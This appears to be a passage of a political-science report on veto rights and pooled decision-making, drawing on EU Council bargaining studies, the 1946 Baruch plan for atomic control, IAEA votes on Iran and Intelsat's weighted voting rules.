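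To separate influence from luck, researchers could look for cases where one government's position changed and the others' did not, for example after an election. If the outcome moved towards the new position, that government probably had some effect on it. They would have to report the worst results as well as the average, since a state may value its veto for the rare decision that would do it serious harm.

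No existing data set offers all this. Data on the EU come closest, because its members gave up their vetoes subject by subject over several decades, and since the late 1990s researchers have interviewed the people involved. But the DEU data begin in 1999, twelve years after the Single European Act moved most single-market decisions to majority voting.

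## What happened to influence in the European Union as vetoes were removed

EU members gave up their vetoes in stages, through treaties that took effect in 1987, 1993, 1999, 2003 and 2009. Von Ondarza and Stürzer point out that every treaty change has moved more subjects from unanimity to majority voting, eventually including police cooperation. Taxation and most foreign policy still need unanimity. Because the Council has used both rules at the same time, researchers can compare how governments fared under each.

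If states lose influence when they lose a veto, small states and states with unusual views should get less of what they want where a majority can outvote them. If powerful states prevail under any rule, France and Germany should get more of what they want than Finland or Luxembourg, whether or not the treaty requires unanimity. The claim that pooling adds influence is harder to test this way, because it mainly concerns decisions that a veto would have blocked, and most of the data cover only laws that passed.

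### Large states did no better than small ones

Golub compared how well large and small states did on 162 disputed issues from 66 proposals that the Council negotiated between 1999 and 2001, when the EU had fifteen members. Across 44 pairings of a large state with a small one, every significant difference favoured the small state. With missing positions left blank, France did worse than Finland, Sweden, Denmark and Ireland; Italy did worse than Finland and Sweden; and Germany did worse than Finland. Filling in the missing positions added Austria and Luxembourg to the small states that did better than a large one.

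The biggest of the seven gaps, between France and Finland, was 893 on a scale of salience-weighted loss that runs to 10,000. On an issue of average salience, that is equivalent to France ending up about 15 points further from what it wanted than Finland did, on a 100-point scale. Golub's summary for the LSE blog (2013) adds that France did no better than the smaller states even on farm policy, and neither did Germany on the internal market. Britain was the only large state that did about as well as the most successful small ones.

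Golub warns that France and Germany might have won more before or after these three years. Germany's results, at least, hardly changed over the following decade. From 1999 to 2009, Germany's average salience-weighted loss was 23 on a scale of 0 to 100, compared with just under 20 for the other members. It did significantly worse than twelve of them and did not do significantly better than any.

Earlier researchers had concluded that member states had nearly equal success in negotiations. Brown (2018), in *Are Some States Luckier than Others in the Council*, recounts that Stefanie Bailer found in 2004 that success varied only slightly among the fifteen members. In 2009, Javier Arregui and Robert Thomson found no clear winners, using data from before and after the EU's eastward enlargement. They found that each government's wins and losses in individual negotiations roughly cancelled out over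 many issues. Cross (2013), in *Everyone’s a winner (almost)*, takes a similar view.

Golub disagrees with these researchers partly over statistics. But none of them found that large states get more of what they want, so the evidence is against the simplest form of the third view, at least for ordinary EU laws.

A government's visible effort is also a poor guide to its success. Cross counted how often governments intervened in negotiations and found that those that intervened more got outcomes further from what they wanted. The explanation on the LSE (2013) blog is that governments intervene when the talks are going badly for them and can keep quiet when they are already winning.

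### Whether the small states were lucky

Brown first replied to Golub with a thought experiment in which France, Germany and Britain are so dominant that every EU law follows the model of one of the three, and each wins a third of the time. A small state with no hope of getting its own model adopted might back one of theirs. If it often picks the winner, it will have a better record than any of the three, even though it has no influence.

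Brown compares this to a meeting at which politicians, one from each member state, must choose a language for a joint statement. Because nobody would consider Estonian, the Estonian politician will probably accept English readily and then seem to have got their way. The French politician may hold out for French and lose.

In the 2018 article, Brown tested whether small states start from easier positions, using data on 331 disputed issues from 1996 to 2008. For each issue, Brown calculated the average position of all the governments and how far each one was from it. The five largest members, which here included Spain, were on average 3.17 points further from this average than the ten smaller ones. In 14 of the 50 pairings of a large and a small state, the difference was significant even after a strict correction for the number of comparisons, and in all 14 the small state was closer to the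 average.

This matters because governments near the average tend to do better. Arregui and Thomson had estimated that each extra point of distance from the average put a government 0.57 points further from the outcome. A typical gap in Brown's data was five or six points, which would put a large state only about 3 points further from the outcome. Brown does not claim that this explains all of the small states' success.

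Closeness to the average position can't explain Sweden's success. In Brown's data Sweden was slightly further from the average than France, but in Golub's it was one of the states that did much better than France. Golub also allowed for how extreme each state's positions were, and France and Germany still did worse than the small states. Brown's broader suggestion is harder to rule out. If a small state's ministry copies German product standards years before the Commission proposes an EU law, the interviews will record the small state's position as its own. The Brussels data start too late to show where that position came from.

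### How results differed between the two rules

Golub also analysed issues under majority voting separately from those under unanimity. He estimated how much worse each of the four largest states did than the eleven smaller ones, after allowing for factors such as extreme positions, diplomatic connections and holding the Council presidency.

| | Majority voting | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|
| France's extra loss | 735 | 52 |
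| Germany's extra loss | 368 | 135 |
| Extra loss per point of extremity | 43 | 73 |
| Observations | 1,254 | 593 |

France and Germany both did worse than the small states under majority voting, but neither difference was statistically significant under unanimity. Golub suggests that every state can use its veto effectively, whatever its size. If so, a veto is worth more to France than critics of small-state vetoes usually assume, and France loses influence relative to smaller members when all states give up their vetoes.

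The evidence for this is fairly weak. The difference between France's two figures is only about 1.8 times its standard error, and for Germany the ratio is 0.6, which could easily be chance. Because the figures compare states with each other, they also cannot show whether majority voting made France worse off, Finland better off, or both.

Under majority voting, governments with close working relationships in Brussels did better, and so did those that took positions on fewer issues. Neither factor made a difference under unanimity. This makes sense, because a government with a veto can stop a decision without allies. Holding the presidency helped about equally under both rules.

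The row on extremity is the hardest for defenders of the veto to explain. In these data, extreme positions led to larger losses under unanimity, even though a government far from the others should benefit most from being able to block. This may be partly because a veto does not help a government that wants more change than the others. Governments may also have cared more about the subjects that still required unanimity, which would increase their weighted losses.

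Lundgren, Bailer and colleagues, in *Bargaining success in the reform of the Eurozone*, found the opposite. They studied 39 disputed issues from the reforms of 2010 to 2015, when governments set up rescue funds, tightened budget rules and agreed on common supervision of banks. They scored each state from 0 to 100, where 100 means it got exactly what it wanted. The average was 60.8, and nearly all member states scored between 55 and 75. Germany, France and Italy were among the five least successful.

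Some of these reforms went through the EU's ordinary legislative procedure, in which only the Commission can propose a law, and both a qualified majority in the Council and the European Parliament must approve it. The rest needed unanimity. Lundgren and colleagues estimated that a government 20 points from the average position lost about 4 points of success under unanimity and about 10 under the ordinary procedure. That fits the argument for the veto, since a majority has less reason to satisfy a government whose vote it doesn't need. But the difference between the rules is statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level.

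Agreeing with the Commission mattered much more, raising a government's score by about 26 points under unanimity and 55 under the ordinary procedure. A state that loses its veto may therefore depend more on the Commission, which writes the proposals, as well as on the other states. The effect of majority voting is hard to isolate because the ordinary procedure also gives the Commission and the Parliament more power.

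Golub and Lundgren's team disagree about which rule disadvantages an isolated government more. Golub studied everyday laws among fifteen governments, while Lundgren's team studied a financial crisis among up to 28, so both could be right about their own cases. Neither result is a safe basis for predicting how an isolated government would fare in another organisation.

### Germany's losses and Germany's influence

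Germany scored low, although many people thought it had dictated the euro reforms. Lundgren and colleagues suggest that its score was low because it often took an extreme position and then had to give up more than governments in the middle. When they compared each outcome with a simple forecast based on all the governments' positions, they found that Germany had moved outcomes towards its own position more than any other member had. Similarly, Spain probably moved the honey law more than Austria did, but it still ended up further from what it wanted.

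Germany also had a weak outside option. Its government was deeply committed to the euro, and the other governments knew that it had no credible way to leave. In 2010 Germany, Britain, the Czech Republic and Slovakia opposed the first rescue fund, the European Financial Stability Facility. They gave in, but in return France, Italy and others accepted that the IMF would normally take part in rescues, as Germany, Britain and the Czechs wanted. In the scores, Germany lost completely on the first issue and won completely on the second.

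The bargaining scores leave out proposals that Germany kept off the agenda. German resistance kept joint eurozone debt, or "Eurobonds", out of the reforms. Lundgren and colleagues think such cases were probably exceptions, since Germany also initially resisted several reforms that went ahead. But if Germany used its power mainly to keep Eurobonds off the agenda, its bargaining score would leave out its most valuable gain.

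A tax law from 2009 shows that a state can also lose completely while it holds a veto. Several governments wanted permission to charge a reduced rate of value added tax in restaurants and on some labour-intensive services. Germany opposed this, and experts interviewed about the talks gave the issue the highest possible salience score for Germany. Germany could have blocked the law because EU tax laws need unanimity, but it passed with everything Germany had opposed. The law allowed lower rates without requiring them, so Germany did not have to change its own, which probably made the concession easier than the score suggests.

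### Votes behind a request and shares of the budget

Votes may still matter even if large states, which have more of them, are no more successful overall. Instead of comparing each state's record, Warntjen (2017), in *Do votes matter?*, looked at 216 individual requests in environmental policy between 2004 and 2009, in which governments asked for an exemption, a lower standard or more time to comply. Many requests succeeded, and a request was more likely to succeed the more votes the governments behind it had between them.

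Häge's *Bargaining power in informal decision-making in the Council of the European Union* uses internal records to trace which governments supported which changes at each stage of the Council's 2006 negotiations on the Air Quality Directive. Large countries asked for more changes than small ones, and the size of the group supporting a change was an important factor in whether it entered the text. So a large state may have a poor overall record because it asks for more, even though its votes help each request.

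Both studies concern environmental law, and Warntjen's covers only requests for lenient treatment, but they give a plausible account of what replaces a veto. Under unanimity, Malta can insist on an exemption without allies. Under majority voting, it may still get one if enough other governments join its request, or if the others lose very little by agreeing. In another article, on why the EU passes so many laws despite its high voting threshold, Warntjen (2017) argues that governments change proposals to address reluctant members' particular concerns.

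Votes seem to matter more in deciding how EU money is divided. In *What determines EU decision making?*, Kauppi and Widgrén (2004) compared members' shares of EU spending from 1976 to 2001 with their needs and their voting power. They attributed at least 60 per cent of the spending to voting power and the rest to the EU's declared aims. When they used an index that accounts for governments with similar preferences voting together, the part attributed to voting power rose to as much as 90 per cent. Petróczy and Csató cite later work suggesting that voting power may matter less than these estimates imply but still has a significant effect.

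Luck is a weaker explanation for budget outcomes than for laws. Finland can happen to want the same air quality standard as most other members, but each government wants more of the budget for itself, so a state can't do well simply by agreeing with the rest. Under the rules of that period, small states had many more votes per inhabitant than large ones, so the link between votes and money does not mean that the biggest states took the money. Golub notes that most small members, including some rich ones, gained from EU transfers.

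Whether the votes caused the payments is less clear. Governments often settled voting weights and money in the same negotiations, for instance when a new member joined, so a state that bargained well could get more of both. National leaders also had to agree unanimously on the main multi-year budget deals, so the results do not show what would happen to a state's share if it gave up a veto over spending.

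### Bargaining in the shadow of the vote

Governments usually do not outvote each other, even when a qualified majority is enough. Von Ondarza and Stürzer collected more than 1,300 public votes held under that rule between December 2009 and September 2023. No government voted against in almost 83 per cent of them, though some may have abstained, and every government voted in favour in 64 per cent. The majority rarely outvoted four or more governments.

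Britain was the main exception. It was outvoted 167 times, or in 16 per cent of the votes held while it was a member. That was almost three times as often as Austria, which came second in that period. France was outvoted only five times in almost fourteen years.

These figures rank Britain and France in the opposite order to Golub's results, in which Britain had the best bargaining record of the large states and France the worst. Golub's data are about a decade older. Part of the difference may be that British ministers were more willing to object publicly. The subjects also differed, and Britain lost most often on institutional questions about how the EU should work, where the others outvoted it in 46 per cent of the votes.

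Since Britain left, Hungary, Poland and Bulgaria have been outvoted most often. But von Ondarza and Stürzer found no state or group of states that regularly loses across many subjects, a condition on which Buchanan and Tullock's case for majority rule depends. Hungary's losses, for example, are concentrated in environmental policy, transport and social policy, and justice and home affairs, which includes migration.

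The voting rule can put pressure on ministers even when they reach agreement without voting. Groups of national officials do most of the work on a law and pass what they can't settle to their countries' ambassadors in Brussels. Only the hardest questions reach the ministers. Negotiators at every level know who would win a vote, and they make offers accordingly. Researchers call this bargaining "in the shadow of the vote".

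In the earlier example, one state wants a rule at 30, twenty others want 70, and the present rule is 40. Under majority voting, the twenty could adopt 70 at once. If they prefer to avoid an open conflict and offer 65 instead, the objector will accept, since 65 is better for it than 70, and the record will show a unanimous vote. But the rule will be 35 points from what the objector wanted, whereas with a veto it would have stayed 10 points away. A high rate of consensus therefore does not rule out the loss of influence that defenders of the veto fear.

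Large majorities also seem to show some restraint. Poland, Hungary, the Czech Republic and Slovakia together have about 14 per cent of the EU's population, far too little to form a blocking minority, yet von Ondarza and Stürzer found no case in which the others had outvoted all four. They think that negotiations continue when all four object. The 2015 relocation vote went against three of them, but Poland voted in favour. The rule lets a large majority ignore these four states, but it seldom does so, perhaps because it will need their votes or cooperation on something else.

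Von Ondarza and Stürzer conclude that majority voting mainly pushes governments towards compromise. This is probably right, but without a veto, a reluctant government often has to accept worse terms.

### Fewer unanimous decisions and proposals that stall

Open disagreement has become more common. *EU Council consensus now below pre-Brexit levels*, by the Brussels consultancy EUmatrix, covers more than 1,700 Council decisions between July 2009 and March 2025. Governments adopted over 70 per cent of decisions unanimously from 2020 to 2022, during the pandemic and the start of the war in Ukraine. By early 2025 the figure had dropped below 60 per cent. EUmatrix's *EU Council* (2026), with data to the end of 2025, also describes a trend towards fewer unanimous decisions and names Hungary as the main dissenter.

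These figures count only decisions that every government supported, so they should be compared with von Ondarza and Stürzer's 64 per cent, which makes the drop look moderate. The earlier years may have been unusual, since governments agreed easily on emergency measures. EUmatrix also points to governments that are weak at home, which can win voters by opposing Brussels. Governments are therefore objecting more in public, but we would need new interviews about their positions to know whether they are losing more.

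Vetoes have also become more common over time where decisions still require unanimity, according to *Tracking EU Member States' Vetoes*, an online record of public reports. This is partly because the Lisbon Treaty created a foreign policy chief, whose draft statements gave governments more to block. The record counts every veto equally, although blocking a common minimum rate of corporate tax matters far more than blocking a declaration. It also misses the lasting effect of old vetoes, because the Commission or the presidency may not put forward something that a government has already blocked.

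The voting record has a similar gap, because a proposal that a blocking minority has stopped seldom reaches a vote. Häge's *Gridlock in EU Council Negotiations* tries to correct this by following every legislative proposal published between 2004 and 2025 through the Council's internal documents. This makes it possible to identify which proposals stalled, when, and in which policy areas.

When a blocking minority stops a proposal, each of its members succeeds, including small states that could not have stopped it alone. A count of adopted laws omits blocked proposals, so it makes majority voting look both harsher on minorities and more productive than it is. Von Ondarza and Stürzer point out that talks can go on for years, or fail, if member states split into several large camps.

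### Following the same issue before and after

Governments chose which subjects kept the veto, so none of these comparisons can cleanly isolate its effect. If France did better on issues that needed unanimity, the reason may be the veto or something else about those issues.

States may also ask for something in return for giving up a veto. Ehin (2025), in *The impact of enlargement on the balance of power in the Council*, argues that any serious reform of the Council's voting will depend on large states offering incentives to small ones, such as a different threshold or more freedom to stay out of some policies. If a small state does well after such a reform, the incentives may be the reason, and it might have done badly without them.

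Golub, Brown and Lundgren's team all compare different issues. Following a single issue through a change in the voting rule avoids that problem, though it brings others. A few issues in the history of EU law can be studied this way.

Denmark lost its veto over car exhaust standards in 1987, and the other member states then outvoted it and adopted a common standard that it thought too weak. But in 1989, after the European Parliament insisted on stricter limits, the Council voted by majority to make the limits for small cars about as strict as those in the United States. Countries that opposed strict limits could no longer veto them. This left Denmark closer to what it had wanted than it had ever been with a veto. It owed much of this to the Parliament's new role and to growing public concern about pollution, and the result was not assured in 1987.

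Asylum law is a second case. In 2003 ministers agreed unanimously on minimum standards for receiving asylum seekers, which allowed a country to keep them out of its labour market for up to a year while they waited for a first decision. Asylum law then moved to majority voting, with the Parliament as co-legislator, and in 2008 the Commission proposed cutting the limit to six months. The revised law of 2013 set the limit at nine months, and a further revision in 2024 reduced it to six.

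This looks like what the theory predicts. Once no government could block a change alone, the limit moved in steps that gave reluctant governments part of what they wanted. But governments' views were also changing. Germany cut its waiting period from twelve months to nine in 2013, in line with the new law, and to three a year later, though no EU law required it. A researcher who assumed that Germany still wanted twelve months would have counted the change in the limit as a defeat for Germany, even though its government no longer objected.

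Britain had helped to write the 2003 law and remained bound by it. It could no longer veto the revision, but it used its opt-out from new asylum laws. Britain therefore kept the twelve-month period when the other members reduced theirs to nine.

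## Pooled control of atomic energy and communications satellites

In 1946 governments discussed joint control of uranium mines, reactors and eventually atomic bombs, and in 1964 another group of governments began to own communications satellites together. Both cases concerned control of the equipment itself, whereas EU members vote on laws that national officials then apply. The United States was far ahead of other countries when each negotiation began, so the two cases help to show how much influence voting rights give other states over a country that already has the technology.

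### Spreading atomic plants among countries

In January 1946 the United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission to propose ways of controlling atomic energy. The United States had the only atomic bombs. To prepare the American position, the State Department formed a committee under Dean Acheson, its second-ranking official. Five consultants did most of the work. David Lilienthal, the head of a public power company, chaired the consultants, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer was their main technical expert. The consultants finished *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* in March.

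The consultants doubted that inspectors could stop a state from making bombs if it ran its own atomic plants. They therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority, which would control the world's uranium and thorium and run every plant that could produce bomb material. States could still operate less dangerous reactors with "denatured" fuel, which the consultants wrongly believed was useless for bombs.

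The Acheson–Lilienthal Report said little about how the proposed Atomic Development Authority would make decisions. It left open which questions would need the approval of individual governments, which would go to a UN body such as the Security Council, and which the Authority could settle itself. It relied more on where the plants would be. The United States had all its large plants at home, so other countries had to trust it or secretly build their own. The Authority would build similar plants in other countries until there was a "strategic balance".

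*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* accepts that UN guards could not hold a plant against the country around it. But if one country seized the plants on its territory, the others could take over those on theirs. The report's consultants thought the first country would then need at least a year to make enough bombs to affect a war, which would give the others time to respond.

This would have made the countries' outside options more equal. A state that can take over a plant if the arrangement collapses has less need for a veto while the arrangement lasts. But the protection would have been uneven, because a plant is worth more to a country whose engineers already know how to make bombs, and in 1946 most of those engineers worked for the United States. Countries without a plant would have had none of this protection.

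### Baruch's plan and Gromyko's reply

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American plan. Baruch kept most of the consultants' proposals but gave private firms a larger role in mining and refining. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, his one major change was to add penalties for violations, which the consultants had left out because they did not want to suggest that they mistrusted the Soviet Union.

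In his speech of 14 June, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Bernard Baruch demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violations. Under the UN Charter, the Security Council could punish a state only if all five permanent members (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) agreed. He wanted an exception for atomic energy, so that none of them could use its veto to protect a violator. He argued that a state that seized a plant might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, leaving no time for a long debate.

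Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty that would ban atomic weapons and require states to destroy any they had within three months. Each state would punish violations under its own laws. Two committees under the Security Council would organise the exchange of information and monitor compliance. Gromyko said the veto "should be retained in any circumstances", according to The Press' *Russian Views on Atomic Energy* (1946).

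The Soviet Union had good reason to worry about majority voting. The UN Atomic Energy Commission's *Report to the Security Council* (1946) says the Commission decided by a majority of its twelve members, so seven votes were enough. Of the other eleven members, only Poland was a Soviet ally. A Soviet physicist who advised the delegation expected any control agency to be American in practice. Buchanan and Tullock's case for majority rule did not apply to the Soviet Union, which could expect to lose nearly every vote that mattered to it.

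### The vote of December 1946

By December the two sides disagreed about less than their speeches suggested. *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* (Kihss, 1946), a New York Herald Tribune report, described how Gromyko accepted that inspectors could follow majority rules in their routine work. In February 1947, according to a United Nations record, he agreed that violators "should not be left unpunished". But he still wanted the permanent members to be able to veto punishment. The Commission's draft denied a wilful violator any legal protection "by veto or otherwise", and its working committee could not agree on that wording.

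On 30 December the Commission adopted its report by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Some later accounts place this vote in the Security Council, but the Australian delegation to the United Nations (1946) cabled the result home that evening as a decision of the Commission. The difference is important because the Soviet Union had a veto only in the Council, where the report went next. The Soviet Union used that veto in June 1948, when the other members tried to approve the Commission's work. The General Assembly endorsed the majority plan that November by 40 votes to 6 but could not make the Soviet Union accept it. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

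The dispute over the veto probably did not decide the outcome. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) concluded in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that several causes would each have been enough to make the negotiations fail. Stalin was committed to building a bomb and opposed foreign inspections. A Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted to pursue its policies without outside interference. The Soviet papers in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* also suggest that Stalin and his foreign minister doubted whether an agreement was possible or even desirable.

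American officials were not prepared to give up much either. They wanted the bomb to deter Soviet troops in Europe while their own army was shrinking. *The Quick and the Dead* (Williams, 2005) quotes Baruch's belief that America could get what it wanted if it insisted, because "we've got it and they haven't". A government with that attitude was unlikely to accept a Soviet veto, and probably no other voting rule would have satisfied both sides.

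### A veto hidden in the timetable

Zaidi and Dafoe argue that Baruch's plan contained a "hidden U.S. veto". One of the Authority's first tasks would have been to survey the world's uranium and thorium, so the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory while the United States kept its bombs and went on making more. If the Americans had then pulled out, they would have known much more about Soviet resources and given up very little. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* had similarly reassured American readers that the United States would be in a "favorable position" if the plan broke down during the transition.

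In July 1946 Henry Wallace, the American secretary of commerce, warned Truman that the United States was asking the Soviet Union to reveal its research and its uranium supplies before the United States decided whether to continue toward pooled control. He thought secrecy about these was the only leverage the Soviet Union had.

Under its own report, the Commission would have decided when each stage was complete, and the United States had one of its twelve votes. But the United States would still have had a hidden veto, because it could have refused to hand over its bombs and no majority could have taken them.

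Gromyko's plan had the same fault in reverse. The United States would have destroyed its bombs within three months, and governments would only then have considered how to check that everyone was obeying the treaty. The Soviet Union could have refused inspections after the Americans had disarmed.

A simple calculation shows why neither side wanted to go first. Let G be what a state gains if it goes first and the other side then does its part, L what it loses if the other side stops, and p the probability that the other side carries on. Going first is worthwhile only if:

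pG > (1 − p)L, or p > L ÷ (L + G)

If the possible loss is as large as the gain, the state needs to be more than 50 per cent sure that it can trust the other side, and this rises to more than 90 per cent if the loss is nine times as large. Neither government trusted the other nearly that much, and both thought that a mistake might make them lose a war.

Negotiators can reduce L by dividing the process into small steps in which both sides give something up. But some concessions are hard to divide or reverse. For example, once foreign inspectors learn where a country's mines and plants are, the country cannot take that knowledge back. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any inspections could have been thorough enough for the Americans without seeming to the Soviet Union to threaten its survival, because the inspections would also have provided a list of targets.

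### What the formal veto was worth

Zaidi and Dafoe also think the formal veto was probably worthless, following American critics of Baruch at the time, including Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann. The last sanction for breaking the treaty was war, and the United States could go to war without the Council's approval, so a veto would not have protected the Soviet Union. Abolishing the veto would not have made punishment certain either, because the majority would still have had to be willing to fight. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates were already calling Baruch's veto clause "unrealistic" in private.

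The argument is strong when the violator is a great power, but weaker when it is a small state backed by one. War is often a disproportionate response to a small state's violation, so other states would rather cut off trade or freeze bank accounts. Those measures work best when nearly every country joins in, and the Security Council can oblige them all to do so. A permanent member can therefore protect a friendly government quite well by blocking such a decision.

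### Majority votes on Iran

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, is much weaker than the Authority proposed in 1946. Governments and companies own the mines and reactors, and the Agency's inspectors check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. Its Board has 35 member states with one vote each, and no state has a veto. A simple majority of those voting, not counting abstentions, decides most questions, but the budget needs a two-thirds majority.

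The leading nuclear states have a different advantage, a practically certain seat on the Board. Each year the outgoing Board designates about thirteen members, mainly for their advanced nuclear technology, while most other states must win election. The Soviet Union risked little by joining at the start, even though other members could outvote it, because the Board could not take over its plants or inspect its weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires only states without nuclear weapons to accept inspections of all their nuclear material. The five states that had tested a bomb before 1967 can choose what to open to inspectors.

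If the Board finds that a state has broken its inspection agreement, it can do little more than tell the state to comply, withdraw the Agency's help and report the violation to the Security Council. Only the Council can order sanctions that bind all UN members, and any of its five permanent members can veto them.

In February 2006 the Board voted 27 to 3, with five abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council, after Iran had hidden parts of its nuclear programme for many years. Russia and China voted in favour. In December the Council unanimously imposed sanctions, which Russia and China had spent months weakening. The final text exempted the power reactor that Russia was building for Iran at Bushehr. Russia had more influence in the Council, where it could protect this contract, than on the Board, where it had one vote among 35.

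The Board was more divided on 12 June 2025, when it found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against. Either Russia or China could have blocked the finding if the Board had required unanimity, but the finding did not itself impose sanctions. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States joined nine days later. The vote did not cause the attack, which Israel had prepared long before. But neither government waited for the Security Council's permission, much as Wallace would have expected.

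UN sanctions on Iran returned in September 2025 because negotiators had found a way around the veto in 2015. That year Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme, and the Security Council lifted its sanctions. If a party to the deal complained of a serious violation, the sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany complained in August 2025. Russia and China could not veto the sanctions' return because it required no vote. They wanted the Council to keep the sanctions lifted, but only four of its fifteen members voted for that, and nine votes were needed.

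Because the default outcome had changed, Russia and China kept their vetoes but could not use them to block the sanctions. The other members still could not control how the two countries responded. Both declared the sanctions invalid, and sanctions on Iran hurt less if China keeps buying its oil. When the Council cannot agree, governments can also impose sanctions under their own laws, just as some members of the Wassenaar Arrangement imposed export controls under theirs.

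### The votes in Intelsat

Intelsat, the international consortium for communications satellites, avoided a dispute over equal vetoes by giving the United States most of the votes. The United States signed the interim agreements in 1964 with Western European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. The members owned the satellites jointly, and each member's share of the costs and votes was proportional to its expected use. Each member owned the ground stations in its own country.

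Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recommends early Intelsat as a model for an international AI project. It explains that the figures for expected use came from estimates of telephone traffic. These included domestic calls over more than two thousand kilometres, so calls to places such as Hawaii increased the American share.

The 1964 Intelsat agreement gave the United States 61 per cent of the votes, although Forethought gives 60.1 per cent. New members could receive at most 17 per cent in total, and every founder would give up the same proportion of its votes to make room. The American share could therefore fall only to about 50.6 per cent (83 per cent of 61), close to the guaranteed minimum of 50.5 per cent that Forethought reports. The United States could always block a decision alone and could also pass ordinary decisions alone.

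For fourteen kinds of important decision, the votes in favour had to exceed the American share by at least 12.5 percentage points, which at the start meant 73.5 per cent of the total. The other members held only 39 per cent between them, so they could not pass these decisions without the United States. They could block one if those opposed held more than 26.5 per cent of the votes.

Western Europe had 30.5 per cent of the votes, enough to block decisions if nearly all its governments stayed together. Britain, France and West Germany together had only 20.6 per cent and could not block without other allies. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 per cent, so even with all three on its side the United States was four points short and needed some European support. Britain, France or West Germany could each provide enough votes alone, which gave the Americans a good chance of splitting the Europeans.

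If the members still disagreed after 60 days, the required margin fell to 8.5 points for decisions on satellites, the budget, contracts and launches. The United States could then outvote all of Western Europe with the help of Canada, Australia and Japan. It had insisted on including these three countries in the negotiations as a counterweight to the Europeans.

The Shapley–Shubik index measures how much difference the 60 days made, assuming each of these groups voted together. During the first 60 days, the United States and Western Europe needed each other's votes to pass a decision, and the votes of Canada, Australia and Japan could not change the outcome. Afterwards, the United States could pass a decision with either group.

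| | First 60 days | After 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Western Europe | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Canada, Australia and Japan | 0 | 1/6 |

New members would also weaken the Europeans. Once the newcomers had their full 17 per cent, Western Europe's share would fall to 25.3 per cent. Blocking a decision during the first 60 days would require more than 36.9 per cent, so the Europeans could no longer do it alone. The United States would have more potential partners and would keep its veto.

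Most decisions were unanimous, as they usually are in the EU Council. The Americans also had influence that did not show up in the votes, because COMSAT, a private company that Congress had created in 1962, both represented the United States and managed the system for everyone. The other members voted on technical proposals that COMSAT had prepared, so much of the work was done before the formal decision, as in the IMF.

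### Why the Americans accepted fewer votes

The Europeans considered threatening to build a rival system, but their technology was too far behind, so they accepted these terms. They did secure a promise that all the members would negotiate permanent agreements later. Both sides expected the American lead to shrink and Europe's bargaining position to improve.

The United States cared most about the early decisions. It wanted satellites in geostationary orbit, which stay above the same point on the equator and could serve poor countries with cheaper ground stations. The telephone company AT&T was working on satellites in lower orbits, which needed more expensive ground stations and would mainly have served the busy routes between rich countries. The American government also hoped for a quick success in its space race with the Soviet Union. It got its geostationary system, which covered every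 inhabited continent by 1969, and was willing to accept fewer votes afterwards in return.

The talks on the permanent agreements lasted from 1969 to 1971. Each delegation, including the United States, had one vote at the conferences, and two-thirds of the delegations could amend parts of the text that were still in dispute. Japan and Australia proposed the compromise from which the final draft developed. But the default outcome favoured the Americans, because the interim agreements would stay in force until new ones replaced them. The new agreements needed the approval of states with at least two-thirds of the votes under the interim agreements, and the United States had enough of those votes to block them.

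The United States accepted the new Intelsat terms, which took effect in 1973, although they capped its vote at 40 per cent, however much it used the satellites, and ended COMSAT's management after a transition that lasted until 1979. It may have conceded this partly because breaking its promise would have defeated Intelsat's political purpose of winning friends among other countries. It also kept weighted voting on the Board of Governors, which made the main business decisions. In the Assembly, where governments discussed general policy, each had one vote.

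The Board could adopt an important decision with the support of either at least four governors holding two-thirds of the votes, or all but three of the governors, whatever their share of the votes.

| | Important decisions, 1964 | The same after 60 days | Board, from 1973 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support the United States needs from others | 12.5% of votes | 8.5% of votes | At least three governors with 26.7% of votes, or all other governors except three |
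| Can the others decide without it? | No | No | Yes, if no more than two other governors object |
| Can it block alone? | Yes | Yes | No |
| What other members need to block | Over 26.5% of votes | Over 30.5% of votes | At least four governors with over a third of votes |

The figures for 1964 use the original shares, and those for 1973 assume that the United States had the full 40 per cent. It could then block a decision with the support of any three other governors. By the 1980s its share had fallen to about a quarter because other countries used the satellites more, and it needed three partners with enough votes.

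### Contracts, technology and separate systems

The Europeans wanted contracts, technology and the freedom to build their own satellites. We can judge how useful these voting rights were to them by whether they got what they wanted.

Intelsat members other than the United States did poorly on contracts. The 1964 agreement promised firms in each country a share of the work in proportion to the country's investment, but only if their price and quality were competitive. American firms had a large head start, and COMSAT had ordered the first satellite from the American firm Hughes even before Intelsat existed. American companies were the main contractors for every generation of Intelsat satellites that reached orbit before the organisation was privatised in 2001. European and Japanese firms worked mostly as subcontractors. Their role grew over time, and firms from Britain, France, West Germany,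 Italy and Japan worked on the fifth generation, first launched in 1980.

Lowering the American vote in 1973 did not end American firms' dominance. This was not entirely a defeat for the Europeans, because their governments were divided. Space ministries wanted work for national industry, while the postal and telephone services that funded Intelsat wanted cheap circuits. The growth in subcontracts to European firms is also weak evidence of voting power, since those firms were getting better at building satellites anyway.

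Members did somewhat better on technology. They had free access to the inventions and technical information from Intelsat's own work, and their subcontractors learned by building parts. But American export controls withheld much of the knowledge that came from military programmes. In 1965 a White House directive also barred American agencies from helping other countries build communications satellites that might compete with Intelsat. No vote in Intelsat could change either restriction, because both were set by American law and government policy.

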